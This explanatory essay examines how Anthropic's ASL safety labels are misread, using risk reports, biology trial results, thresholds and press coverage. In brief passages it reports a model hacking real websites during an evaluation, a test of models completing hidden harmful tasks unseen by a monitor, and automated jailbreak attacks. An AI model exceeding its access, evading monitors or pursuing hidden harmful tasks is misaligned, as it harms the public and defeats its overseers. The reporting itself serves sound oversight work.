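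An ASL-3 model has stronger protections than an ASL-2 model, and Anthropic must test them before relying on them. These protections guard against people using the model to make weapons or stealing its weights. A company choosing a model for customer service or accounting is more likely to worry about wrong answers, leaks of customer data, or hidden instructions in a document that the model reads. It can't judge those risks from whether a model is ASL-2 or ASL-3. A biology laboratory might even find an ASL-3 model less convenient, because the classifiers can block legitimate work.

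A certificate also usually comes from someone other than the manufacturer. Anthropic writes the standard, tests its own models and safeguards, and decides whether they meet it. Outsiders review some of this work, but mostly the Risk Reports rather than the label, and on terms that Anthropic has a large part in setting. For example, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* for METR. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the August report and described their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could veto or redact the review, but it made no redactions, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions in response to its comments. The Long-Term Benefit Trust can also request an outside review of a Risk Report, but Mowshowitz notes that it did not do so in August and thinks it should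 next time.

The contractor gap is another reason for caution. A customer who took ASL-3 to mean that the classifiers covered all use of a model would have been wrong for eleven months. Anthropic was wrong for just as long, and had not considered the feedback platforms as a source of risk when it wrote its February report.

Someone who reads the label as a danger rating might avoid an ASL-3 model that suits their work. Reading it as a certificate might lead to the opposite mistake, trusting the same model with tasks that ASL-3 has no bearing on.

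### Where Anthropic states the risk

Anthropic gives its actual judgments about risk in its Risk Reports and, more briefly, in the system cards for new models. In the reports, it separately assesses how much risk its systems add to the risk from other developers, and how much risk there would be if every developer had similar models and practices.

In February 2026 Anthropic reached these verdicts:

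| Threat | Protections listed in the summary | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Sabotage by AI models | Internal monitoring, security controls, audits for dangerous goals | Very low but not negligible |
| Automated research | Monitoring of research abilities, checks for dangerous goals | Very low |
| Known kinds of chemical and biological weapons | ASL-2 or ASL-3 protections, depending on the model | Very low but not negligible |
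| New kinds of chemical and biological weapons | Monitoring of abilities | Low, with substantial uncertainty |

The analysis focused on Claude Opus 4.6 for all four threats, so one model with one label received different verdicts for different threats. The summary mentions ASL protections for only one of the threats. For that threat, Anthropic examined models under ASL-2 separately from models under ASL-3, but its summary gives one verdict for both groups, which would have had different ratings on a danger scale.

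METR (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the sabotage risk from Opus 4.6 was very low but not negligible. However, it found several of the supporting claims weak, and said it would have been less confident if the model had not already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. METR (2026) also concluded that Anthropic had not adequately supported its "very low" verdict on automated research, and criticised the rigour of the overall argument. This does not imply that METR thought the risk was high.

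Anthropic's risk verdicts have also changed while the label has not. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 5 in July 2026, it assessed the model's overall alignment risk (the risk from misaligned behaviour) as very low and gave it the same ASL-3 protections as Claude Opus 4.8. In the August Risk Report, Anthropic raised its verdict on misalignment in high-stakes settings to "low". In the September system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic repeated the new verdict and attributed the change to greater uncertainty after "recent incident disclosures related to model behavior in cybersecurity evaluations".

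Anthropic wrote in August that its arguments probably still supported "very low", but that it chose the higher rating because of the uncertainty. It had also asked Claude Mythos 5 to review the draft, with access to internal messages, documents and code, and published the result. The Next Web reports that the review called the section candid and largely faithful, but criticised one part as "more reassuring than the full record supports". The review also revealed that senior people at the company had disagreed about raising the rating.

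Mowshowitz agrees that the risk is "low" but points out that Anthropic could hardly have concluded anything lower. One of Anthropic's main claims is that the risk from deliberately engineered misalignment, such as someone secretly corrupting a model's training data, is low, and the total risk cannot be smaller than one of its parts. He also doubts that Anthropic would notice a serious problem. In one evaluation, he writes, an AI had unintended internet access 141,006 times, which included three incidents of hacking real websites, and Anthropic found out only when events at OpenAI prompted it to look back.

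The other August verdicts were also less reassuring than February's. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on a security blog, reports that two threat categories moved up, though neither rose above "low". It gives the verdict on automated research as "low" too, but with noticeably less conviction. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that the conviction weakened because Anthropic's most concrete tests no longer registered improvements in its models, including Model 2, which it had no plans to release.

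Anthropic said that its models might significantly help the relevant attackers with new kinds of chemical and biological weapons but did not meet its threshold. It had recently changed that threshold from AI that could "significantly help" such attackers to AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human experts. A model can therefore become more dangerous without any change in the protections that Anthropic's policy calls for.

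These verdicts are much closer to a danger rating than the ASL label is, but they have limits. They cover only catastrophic risks, and Mowshowitz finds it odd that cyberattacks are still not among the main threats. They are also judgements in words rather than measured probabilities. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, which discusses Anthropic's newest models, Mowshowitz (2026) describes the assessments as "a function of vibes", because Anthropic gathers a great deal of data and then decides informally whether the new model has crossed a line. He thinks most of the resulting decisions are good and tentatively agrees that misalignment risk "remains 'low'" for these models. But he rejects Anthropic's finding that the models had not reached the threshold for automated research, citing a METR estimate that AI was speeding up AI research inside the company by a factor of about 1.9.

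## The label read as a measured capability

Readers also commonly take the ASL number as a test result. They assume that Anthropic tested a model, found that it had "ASL-3 capabilities", such as the ability to help someone build a weapon, and labelled it accordingly. This is a claim about what the model can do, regardless of the protections around it, so anyone can check it against Anthropic's published test results.

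People who follow the field closely read the label this way too. On the technology forum Hacker News, the user lebovic, who took part in Anthropic's weapons trial of Claude Sonnet 3.7, wrote of "previous ASL-3 models, which already showed material uplift". Uplift is the help a model gives beyond what other tools offer. *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, an article about Claude Opus 4 from the research organisation Epoch AI, first describes ASL-3 as a set of protections, then in the next sentence calls it a "threshold" for models that can significantly help people with basic training to obtain and use weapons of mass destruction.

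### The case for this reading

Anthropic's first policy supports reading the label as a measured capability. In version 1.0, Anthropic defined an ASL-3 model by its abilities and introduced the levels as "a series of AI capability thresholds". But it dropped this sense of the term in October 2024, seven months before it released any model under ASL-3.

The better argument for this reading comes from May 2025, when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3 and Claude Sonnet 4 under ASL-2 on the same day. It assessed both models under the same policy, using largely the same tests. Opus 4 did better on most of the tests that mattered, and Anthropic gave this as its reason for treating the two models differently. In the plain-language summary on its Transparency Hub, a set of web pages about its practices, Anthropic (2025) listed both models' weapons-trial scores just below the two release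 decisions. A reader of that page would reasonably, and correctly, conclude that the labels reflected a measured difference.

But a difference between two models doesn't show that either has crossed a threshold, and Anthropic did not conclude that Opus 4 had crossed one.

### The decision on Claude Opus 4

Anthropic chose ASL-3 for Claude Opus 4 before it had finished testing the model, for reasons that did not depend on the model's scores. Earlier in 2025, it had judged Claude Sonnet 3.7 far enough below the weapons threshold for ASL-2, but had seen some improvement on tasks related to biological weapons. After that launch, Anthropic decided to give its next leading model the stronger protections even if it had not established that the model needed them. It wanted the protections ready before they were required, and it expected to need practice running them.

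Most of the tests could not show that a model has a dangerous ability. The Claude 4 system card distinguishes rule-out evaluations from rule-in evaluations, and Anthropic prioritized rule-out evaluations for these two models. A model that does badly on a rule-out evaluation is below the threshold, but one that does well may or may not be above it. A rule-in evaluation is meant to show that a model has crossed the threshold. It is much harder to run because it sets a higher bar and usually involves a trial with human participants.

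The most informative test was a trial of how well people could plan to acquire a biological weapon. Anthropic recruited outside participants through two contractors and gave groups of eight to ten people up to two days to draft a complete plan. The control group had only basic internet resources, while the other groups also had a Claude model with its safeguards removed. Staff at the consultancy Deloitte graded the plans against a detailed rubric covering the key steps.

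The control group scored 25% on average, the Sonnet 4 group 42% and the Opus 4 group 63%. Anthropic reports the improvement as a ratio, which was 1.70 for Sonnet 4 and 2.53 for Opus 4. It had decided that a ratio of up to 2.8 would keep the risk acceptable and that a ratio of 5 or more would add significant risk. Opus 4's ratio was below 2.8, but Anthropic considered it too close to rule out that the model had reached the threshold.

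That caution was sensible, because the groups were small. Anthropic gives a margin of ±13 percentage points for both the control group and the Opus 4 group. If both averages were off by that much in opposite directions, the true ratio could be as low as 1.3 or as high as 6.3, a range that includes both of Anthropic's cut-offs.

The trial could also hardly have shown that a model had crossed the threshold, though its result could be reassuring or inconclusive. The control group averaged 25%, so even a perfect score in the Opus 4 group would have given a ratio of only 4. Anthropic's alternative mark for significant risk was a "raw uplift" of 0.8. If that means the difference between the two averages, it was also unreachable, because the difference could not exceed 0.75.

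Other evaluations pointed in different directions:

| Evaluation | Anthropic's mark | Sonnet 3.7 | Sonnet 4 | Opus 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons-planning trial, ratio to control group | Up to 2.8 acceptable; 5 or more a significant risk | 1.53 | 1.70 | 2.53 |
| Long virology task 1 | Below 0.50 rules out; above 0.80 rules in | Below Sonnet 4 | 0.55 | 0.83 |
| Long virology task 2 | Same | Below Sonnet 4 | 0.635 | 0.72 |
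| Weapons knowledge, questions answered better than experts | More than 80% (27 of 33) | 18 | 17 | 17 |
| Virology questions with images | Expert average of 22.1% | Above | Above | Above |
| Designing virus DNA that evades screening | Usable design that also evades screening | Not met | Not met | Not met |

In the long virology tasks, a model with software tools had to design the steps for acquiring a dangerous virus, including the laboratory protocols, and get every part right. The model had five attempts for both scores. On the first task, Opus 4 passed Anthropic's threshold for ruling a model in. On the weapons knowledge questions, it did no better than Sonnet 4 and slightly worse than Sonnet 3.7, although Anthropic considered the human grading unreliable.

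Sonnet 4's label did not follow mechanically from these numbers either. The model's virology scores fell in the middle zone, where Anthropic's rule called for further evaluation, and it beat the experts on the questions with images. Anthropic set the image test aside because even Sonnet 3.7 had passed it. The company noted that Sonnet 4 was below the rule-in mark on the virology tasks, and released it under ASL-2. Anthropic also acknowledged that the planning trial had used an earlier and probably weaker version of Sonnet 4.

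Expert opinion helped distinguish Opus 4 from Sonnet 4. Deloitte's biosecurity staff questioned both models for three days and reported substantially increased risk from Opus 4 in some parts of acquiring a weapon, but only limited improvement in Sonnet 4. Some outside testers told Anthropic that Opus 4 was qualitatively different from any model they had tested. But Deloitte's testers found that both models made critical errors that would have stopped many attackers. Every participant in the planning trial also made at least one critical mistake.

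Consistent with this mixed evidence, Anthropic wrote in its release announcement that it had "not yet determined" whether Opus 4 needed ASL-3. It kept open the option of removing the protections.

Even a clear result from Anthropic's own evaluations would have covered only biological weapons, although the threshold also concerned chemical, radiological and nuclear ones. Anthropic relied on British and American government institutes for analysis of chemical risks. The US National Nuclear Security Administration ran the nuclear and radiological tests, and Anthropic does not publish their results. Anthropic also wrote that it was unsure how uplift in an evaluation translates to the real world, where an attacker needs materials, persistence and practical laboratory skill.

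### Being above a threshold and failing to rule it out

Because Anthropic had to treat any model it could not clear as having crossed the threshold, a model's real ability and Anthropic's knowledge of that ability can vary separately. This gives four possible cases:

| | Anthropic concludes that the model is below the threshold | Anthropic cannot conclude this |
|---|---|---|
| **The model is below the threshold** | ASL-2, correctly | ASL-3, as a precaution |
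| **The model is above the threshold** | ASL-2, by mistake | ASL-3, which the model needs |

Both cases in the right-hand column lead to ASL-3. Opus 4 belongs in that column, but in May 2025 nobody knew which row it belonged in. The label is mainly evidence of a model's column, so someone who reads it as a measured capability mistakenly puts every ASL-3 model in the bottom row. The label is imperfect evidence even of the column, because the policy allowed Anthropic to apply a higher standard than it was sure a model needed.

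An ASL-2 label likewise does not prove that a model lacks the ability, because tests can miss what a model can do. The case at the bottom left, a dangerous model with only the weaker protections, should worry Anthropic most. lebovic recalled that one non-expert in the Sonnet 3.7 trial "got huge uplift", and regards evaluations as a lower bound on what people can get out of a model. Sonnet 3.7 was an ASL-2 model with an average ratio of 1.53. One recollection cannot show that it was above the threshold, but an average over a small group can hide a large benefit to one person.

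### Threshold numbers and level numbers

Someone who looks up the thresholds to find out what an ASL-3 model can do also runs into the mismatch between threshold numbers and level numbers for AI research. In the Claude 4 system card, Anthropic made it harder to see by using a second set of names:

| Name in the 2025 policy | Name in the Claude 4 system card | Protections required |
|---|---|---|
| CBRN-3 | ASL-3 threshold | ASL-3 for misuse and security |
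| CBRN-4 | ASL-4 threshold | ASL-4 for misuse and security (expected) |
| Two-to-eight-hour software tasks | Checkpoint, or "ASL-3 autonomy threshold" | ASL-3 security as a goal |
| AI R&D-4 | "ASL-4 autonomy" | ASL-3 security and an affirmative case |
| AI R&D-5 | "ASL-5 autonomy" | At least ASL-4 security and an affirmative case |

A model with "ASL-4 autonomy" would therefore have needed ASL-3 security. Anthropic itself sometimes missed this. It wrote that Sonnet 4's research performance was well below the thresholds that "would warrant ASL-4 protections", but the threshold it had been testing for did not require ASL-4 protections. Readers of such phrases can easily conclude that Anthropic has an ASL-4 model or is about to have one.

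The research tests also show why ASL-3 is a poor guide to a model's general ability. Opus 4 passed one of the two checkpoint tests, which required writing an efficient program to remove near-duplicate entries from a file. It failed the other, solving an average of 16.6 out of 42 difficult software problems when passing required more than half. Every Anthropic researcher surveyed agreed that it could not do the work of an entry-level colleague. The weapons threshold, not these results, was the reason for its ASL-3 label.

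Anthropic can also meet a threshold's requirements for a model that has not crossed it, as it did for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. On a later version of the Transparency Hub, Anthropic (2026) explained that the model had reached the top of most of the company's automated research tests, so those tests could no longer rule out AI R&D-4. Anthropic instead asked 16 of its researchers whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, and none thought it could. ASL-3 security was already in place, and Anthropic met the other requirement anyway with its sabotage report. Anyone who inferred the model's research ability from its safeguards would have overestimated that ability.

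The 2026 documents use another numbering system. CB-1 is the threshold for known kinds of chemical and biological weapons and roughly corresponds to the old CBRN-3. CB-2 is the threshold for new kinds. There are also two "autonomy threat models". The first depends partly on how much people rely on an AI system and what it has access to, so it doesn't measure ability alone. ASL-3 protections, "CB-1 capabilities" and "autonomy threat model 1" can all apply to a current model without conflict.

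### Releases after Claude Opus 4

Once Anthropic had ASL-3 protections in place, it had less reason to find out whether a model needed them, and it concentrated on the next threshold, ASL-4. The table of contents of the Claude Opus 4.1 addendum first lists evaluations for ruling out ASL-4, then "additional" automated ones for ASL-3. For Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic ran a virology trial with human participants and two rounds of expert testing for ASL-4, one of them with a US government centre.

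Anthropic later stated in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 that it may spend less time on whether a model has crossed a threshold if the relevant protections already exist. This is reasonable, since the answer would not change what Anthropic does. It also means that a later model's ASL-3 label may not be based on any new finding about that model.

The main releases from May 2025 and from November 2025 to October 2026 were as follows. The lower weapons threshold is CBRN-3 or its successor CB-1, and the higher one is CBRN-4 or CB-2.

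| Model | Released | Protections, as Anthropic described them | Conclusion about the weapons thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | May 2025 | ASL-2 Standard | Lower ruled out |
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | ASL-3 Standard | Lower not ruled out; higher ruled out |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | ASL-3 Standard | Higher not crossed, but becoming hard to rule out |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | ASL-3 Standard | Higher not crossed |
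| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | February 2026 | ASL-3 Standard | Preliminary assessment only; at or below Opus 4.6 on automated tests |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | Equal to or stronger than "historical ASL-3 protections" | Safeguards for the lower threshold applied |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | April 2026 | Equal to or stronger than "historical ASL-3 protections" | Safeguards for the lower applied; higher not crossed |
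| Claude Opus 4.8 | May 2026 | No ASL number; "under CB-1 capabilities" | Safeguards for the lower applied |
| Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 | June 2026 | No ASL number; "under CB-1 capabilities" | Treated as having crossed the lower; higher not crossed, but less clearly than before |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | June 2026 | No ASL number; "under CB-1 capabilities" | Treated as having crossed the lower |
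| Claude Opus 5 | July 2026 | ASL-3 protections | Treated as having crossed the lower; higher not crossed |
| Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 | September 2026 | ASL-3 protections | Treated as having crossed the lower; higher not crossed |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | September 2026 | ASL-3 protections | Treated as having crossed the lower; higher not crossed |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | September 2026 | Same as Opus 5 | Treated as having crossed the lower; higher not crossed |
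| Claude Haiku 5.5 | October 2026 | Same as Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 | Treated as having crossed the lower; higher not crossed |

In 2026, Anthropic usually says that it "conservatively" treats a model as having CB-1 capabilities. In its summary for Opus 5, Anthropic wrote that it was hard to say with full confidence whether any of its models had passed the lower threshold. It had left the same question open when it released Opus 4 more than a year earlier.

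Some of Anthropic's statements suggest that it now leans towards thinking that its models are above the lower threshold, which it did not claim about Opus 4. It wrote of Sonnet 5 that "we think it is capable of significantly helping" people with basic training to make known weapons, though it had just described its treatment of the model as conservative. In the summary of the Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 system card, it judged that the model "has CB-1 capabilities". In the body, it wrote only that the results supported the view that the model "may cross" the threshold. The body is the better guide because it gives the evidence. Even so, reading the label as a measured capability is less wrong for a model released in September 2026 than for one released in May 2025.

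The automated tests show little about how far a model is above the threshold. Mythos 5.1 scored 0.81 and 0.87 on the two long virology tasks, against 0.83 and 0.72 for Opus 4 more than 15 months earlier. The scoring may have changed, so the figures might not be strictly comparable, but Mythos 5.1 is far more capable than Opus 4 and scored about the same on the first task. Anthropic has also changed how it interprets scores above 0.80. In 2025 such a score ruled a model in, and now Anthropic calls it "notable".

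### Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, released in June 2026, are the same underlying model with different safeguards, as are the later Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the first pair, Mythos 5 went to a small number of trusted partners, beginning with organisations that defend important software.

Fable 5 had extra classifiers for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, frontier AI development, and attempts to copy the model by collecting its answers. According to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), Fable 5 passed riskier requests to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic found that Fable 5 therefore performed about as well as Opus 4.8 on cybersecurity tasks, while Mythos 5 was much better than both at writing working attacks on software.

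If a label measured capability, it could describe either the underlying model or the product people can use. Anthropic built an automated attacker from a version of Claude Opus 4.7 without safety training and had it try to get several models to carry out realistic cyberattack tasks. The attacker succeeded on most tasks with Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, but on only 5% with Fable 5. The difference comes from Fable 5's safeguards, since its underlying model is much stronger than Opus 4.6. Someone who tested only the public products would wrongly conclude that Fable 5 was worse at hacking than Opus 4.6.

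The Transparency Hub gives no ASL number for Fable 5 or Mythos 5. Its entries say Anthropic decided to deploy each model "under CB-1 capabilities and autonomy threat model 1". The wording is odd because Anthropic normally releases a model *under* protections and *with* capabilities. The system card uses "ASL-3" for the classifiers that block harmful chemical and biological uses, which Anthropic says it has deployed with all its recent frontier models. The additional classifiers that distinguish Fable 5 from Mythos 5 have no ASL number. Calling Fable 5 "an ASL-3 model" is defensible as shorthand for the protections it shares with other models, but it leaves out the ones that most affect what a user can do with it.

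Anthropic did use the label for the next pair, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, writing that it had deployed both "with ASL-3 protections". The two have identical weights, so they would also share a label if it measured the underlying model. But a biologist could not use the label to work out which of the two would help with a sensitive experiment.

Mythos 5 also shows how much a model's abilities can grow without a change of level. Anthropic judged that it had not crossed CB-2, but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". Anthropic thought Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. It had reworded the threshold two weeks earlier. The same evidence might have put Mythos 5 over the threshold as previously worded, but the model still would not have had a new ASL number.

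### How much the label reveals

An ASL-3 label should make a reader think it more likely that a model is above the lower weapons threshold. How much more likely depends on how often Anthropic fails to clear models that are below it. To use invented numbers, suppose one new model in five is above the threshold and Anthropic correctly declines to clear 95% of those.

| Share of below-threshold models that Anthropic cannot clear | Chance that a model under ASL-3 is above the threshold |
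|---|---|
| 10% | 70% |
| 50% | 32% |
| 90% | 21% |

The label is strong evidence in the first case but nearly worthless in the last, because the reader put the chance at 20% before seeing it. As Anthropic's models began to pass most of the quick biology tests, the real situation moved towards the bottom of the table. Newer models are also more likely to be above the threshold, but a reader learns that from the general progress of AI and the test results, without the label.

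ASL-2 was in this respect the more informative label. To keep a leading model at ASL-2, Anthropic had to show that it fell short of the ASL-3 threshold, so the label reflected a conclusion about ability, though one that could be wrong. By 2026 Anthropic was using ASL-3 protections or their equivalent even for models that were not its strongest. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 states that the model did not advance Anthropic's capability frontier, and the *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 states that the model was not more capable overall than Fable 5. Claude Haiku 5.5, a small model for high-volume work, got the same weapons protections as Opus 5 based on automated tests alone.

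The label also cannot rank the models that share it. Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos Preview reproduced 83% of the known software flaws in one large cybersecurity test, compared with 67% for Opus 4.6. Both had protections of at least ASL-3 strength. Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview to selected partners because of its cyber abilities, but said its scaling policy had not required the restriction. In another test, models tried to complete a hidden harmful task while an automated monitor could see their actions but not their reasoning. Opus 5.5 succeeded 49% of the time and Haiku 5.5 succeeded 6% of the time, although Anthropic treats both as CB-1 models.

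## The label read as a score out of four

Anthropic has never set a top level for its AI Safety Levels, but Axios reported in May 2025 that Claude Opus 4 was at Level 3 on a "four-point scale". That makes the label sound like a grade of three out of four, one step from the worst case. The Post Millennial repeated the scale, and The American Bazaar changed Level 3 on that scale to "a level three risk". Other outlets called ASL-3 Anthropic's highest tier, which is hard to reconcile with a fourth level above it.

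### Where the four came from

A year before the Axios report, *Generative AI in Cybersecurity* (2024) had already described Anthropic as defining four AI safety levels.

When Anthropic announced its first policy in September 2023, it summarized the levels in four bullet points. The first three covered ASL-1, ASL-2 and ASL-3. The last covered "ASL-4 and higher (ASL-5+)", which Anthropic had not yet defined because it was too far from the systems of the time. Someone who counts the bullets could conclude that there are four levels, but the last bullet covers any number of levels.

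Axios probably took its wording from a diagram that Anthropic published with the announcement. The diagram appears to have shown four boxes, the last labeled "ASL-4+", with the words "significantly higher risk" in the box for ASL-3. That would explain the four points, if Axios dropped the plus sign, and the phrase it put in quotation marks, which does not occur in the announcement's text. "Higher" would then mean higher than the risk from the large models of 2023, which were in the previous box.

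Reporters were still using the 2023 material when Opus 4 came out. In *Claude 4 Envisions a Future Where AI Models Could Blackmail*, Pastor explained the new model's level with the old four-bullet list and an Anthropic image captioned "AI Safety Levels". Pastor kept the note that ASL-4 and above were undefined. The list also still put Claude at ASL-2, even though the article was about a Claude model under ASL-3.

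The table in version 1.0 of the full policy has five rows, but the ASL-4 row contains only a promise to define the level later, and the "ASL-5+" row contains an ellipsis. A reporter working from this table might have written "five-point scale", which would have been wrong for the same reason.

Biosafety levels may have reinforced the idea that there are four AI Safety Levels, because Anthropic loosely modelled its scheme on them and there are exactly four. *Generative AI in Cybersecurity* mentions that model in the sentence just before it counts four AI levels. This is only suggestive, since counting the bullets alone would also give four. By contrast, *Measurement challenges in AI catastrophic risk governance and safety frameworks* (2024) points out that Anthropic's levels are open-ended, unlike biosafety levels, which stop at four.

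### The case for counting to four

A level number means little without some idea of the scale. Readers would expect very different things from level 3 of 3 and level 3 of 10, so a reporter with only one sentence to spare has to give some indication of the range.

Anthropic's chief executive had also described four levels. *Dario Amodei's prepared remarks from the UK AI Safety Summit*, from November 2023, go through ASL-1 to ASL-4 one at a time and mention no higher level. Amodei said ASL-4 would apply, roughly, when AI systems became capable of near-human autonomy or became the world's main source of at least one serious security threat, such as bioweapons. An official who heard the speech could fairly have reported that Anthropic had four levels.

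Anthropic originally planned to have one more level defined than it was using, so it should have defined four levels by the time a model came under ASL-3. If it had followed that plan, Axios would have been right about how many levels existed in May 2025, but still wrong to imply that the fourth was the last.

### A ladder with no top

In version 1.0, Anthropic promised to define tests for ASL-4 before training ASL-3 models, tests for ASL-5 before training ASL-4 models, and so on. It chose this approach because the higher levels concerned systems that nobody had built. The highest biosafety levels, by contrast, cover germs that already exist. Anthropic compared the work to "building the airplane while flying it" and warned that its early guesses about higher levels would probably look little like the final version. It hoped the framework could extend to extremely powerful AI, which would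 have required adding levels as long as models kept improving.

Later documents also set no highest level. *Anthropic's updated Responsible Scaling Policy*, the October 2024 announcement of version 2.0, mentions "potentially ASL-4 or higher standards" for AI that can do complex AI research independently. In version 2.2, which was in force when Opus 4 came out, Anthropic wrote of "successively higher ASL Standards" as models improved.

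*Measurement challenges in AI catastrophic risk governance and safety frameworks* treats the scale's lack of a top level as a weakness because it adds substantial uncertainty to any risk assessment. This is a fair complaint about planning, since an outsider in 2024 could not have found out what protections Anthropic would give a model two levels up. But declaring ASL-4 the top level would not have answered that question either.

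### ASL-4 when Claude Opus 4 came out

In its September 2023 announcement, Anthropic committed to writing the ASL-4 *measures* before it reached ASL-3. In the table in version 1.0, it stated the promise differently, committing to define the dangerous capabilities and the "warning sign evaluations", which are tests meant to show that a model is getting close to those capabilities.

In March 2025, in version 2.1 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic dropped its commitment to define the next level's evaluations in advance. It explained in the changelog that thresholds "do not naturally come grouped in discrete levels", and promised instead to reconsider the whole list of thresholds whenever it moved to stronger safeguards. Less than two months later, it released Opus 4 under ASL-3.

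On the day of the release, Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* criticized Anthropic for having "ruled out" a need for the ASL-4 Standard without having publicly defined ASL-4. An Anthropic spokesperson answered that the 2023 policy was outdated. After the article was published, the company added that its current policy did define capability thresholds for ASL-4. Obsolete replied that the warning-sign evaluations were still missing.

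Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment stress-testing at Anthropic, went further and called the criticism false in a forum comment he made in a personal capacity. He wrote that the policy clearly specified the ASL-4 thresholds, CBRN-4 and AI R&D-4, and that Anthropic had tested Opus 4 for both and found that it "was not ASL-4".

The two sides were using "define" differently. Anthropic had described an ability that would call for ASL-4 and had tested Opus 4 for it, so the company could sensibly conclude that the model did not need ASL-4. But it had not written the ASL-4 standard itself, and had given little more than the purpose of ASL-4 security, which was to stop states from stealing model weights.

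Hubinger was therefore right that the weapons threshold existed, though AI R&D-4 was a poor second example because, despite its number, it called for ASL-3 security. Obsolete was right on the point that matters most for the label, which is that in May 2025 Anthropic had yet to specify the set of protections it called "ASL-4". A reader who heard "three out of four" would naturally have assumed that the fourth set was already finished.

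### Order without equal steps

The numbers put the protections in order, and in version 1.0 each level included all the measures from the levels below it. But the order doesn't show how far apart the levels are. If Anthropic renamed ASL-1, 2, 3 and 4 as ASL-1, 2, 10 and 50, the order would stay the same. Reading level 3 as 75% would require equal steps and a known top level, and Anthropic's scheme has neither.

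The steps between levels look very unequal. ASL-2 required little beyond what a careful technology company already does, while for ASL-3, security alone occupied about one in twenty employees.

TIME's *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic* calls ASL-4 "the next safety level" without inventing a total number of levels. According to TIME, Anthropic expected ASL-4 to coincide with models that could pose major national security risks or do AI research without human input. The company still considered itself vulnerable to attacks by nation states and aimed to be able to deter them by the time it needed ASL-4.

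Anthropic's later plans give some idea of how difficult that is. For the automated-research threshold in version 3.4, Anthropic plans "moonshot" security projects, including unconventional ones, to reach unprecedented protection against the world's best-resourced attackers. The need for such projects suggests that the remaining work is harder than a score of three out of four would imply.

The levels are just as uneven in capability. ASL-2 covered both Claude 2 in 2023 and the far more capable Claude Sonnet 4 in 2025. A model just inside ASL-3 could be much closer in capability to the best ASL-2 model than to the strongest ASL-3 model.

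The *FLI Governance Framework Figure* (2023) uses Anthropic's ASL names for levels with a fixed step between them, which Anthropic's own levels lack. It comes from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from advanced technology, and is part of a proposal on government regulation of AI. The figure sets ASL-3 at 10²⁶ operations of computation and ASL-4 at 10²⁷, a factor of ten. It also describes ASL-4 in its own terms, as systems with the potential to enable artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most things people can. Readers who remember a finished definition of ASL-4 from 2023 may be remembering this one.

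Even ranking models by level doesn't always work, because a model's security and its protections against misuse can be at different levels. A model with ASL-3 security and ASL-2 protections is neither above nor below one with ASL-2 security and ASL-3 protections.

### "Highest-tier" and "highest yet"

RTTNews' *Anthropic Implements Advanced Safety Controls For Powerful New AI Model* reports that Anthropic activated its "highest-tier safety protocol" for Opus 4. Techzim's *Claude Opus 4 Pushes Boundaries* calls this a move to Anthropic's "highest internal safety level yet". The word "yet" makes the second description accurate, because ASL-3 was the highest level Anthropic had used by then, just as ASL-2 was in 2023, when it applied to Claude 2.

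RTTNews' phrase can mean the same thing, but readers can also take it to mean that Anthropic had reached the end of its scale. Readers who think ASL-3 is the maximum will expect every more dangerous model to get the same protections, rather than expecting Anthropic to announce ASL-4, as Axios' readers would. In May 2025 the policy supported the expectation of ASL-4, since Anthropic intended to write a stricter standard.

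ASL-3 is still the highest level in use. Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report includes an appendix on "ASL-2 and ASL-3 protection levels", the only two levels Anthropic distinguishes among its current protections.

The number of levels therefore depends on the document a reader picks up:

| Document | Levels it presents | Top entry |
|---|---|---|
| Announcement, September 2023 | Four bullet points | "ASL-4 and higher (ASL-5+)", undefined |
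| Policy version 1.0, September 2023 | Five rows | "ASL-5+", followed by an ellipsis |
| Amodei's speech, November 2023 | Four | ASL-4, with a rough trigger |
| Policy version 2.2, May 2025 | Two specified standards, ASL-2 and ASL-3 | ASL-4, named but not specified |
| Risk Report, February 2026 | Two levels of current protection | ASL-3 |

### When the number stops rising

In Version 3.0, from February 2026, Anthropic stopped using future ASLs to set out what more capable models would need. Readers can therefore no longer assume that a sufficiently dangerous model would eventually get a higher number.

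The threshold for new kinds of chemical and biological weapons is the clearest case. It requires a far more serious ability than the one that first called for ASL-3. In version 3.4, a model crosses the threshold if a well-resourced team could use it in place of one of the world's leading specialists, of whom there may be only hundreds. Anthropic has in mind a team with millions of dollars and the support of recent PhDs from top programmes, and weapons that could do at least as much damage as COVID-19.

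Anthropic plans to apply protections "at least as strong as" ASL-3 to a wider set of uses, covering the most likely routes to such weapons. It also plans to identify the most worrying routes and share recommendations with policymakers. The protections could become stronger and much broader without Anthropic giving them a new number. Anthropic had expected the nearest threshold in the 2025 policy, CBRN-4, to require ASL-4.

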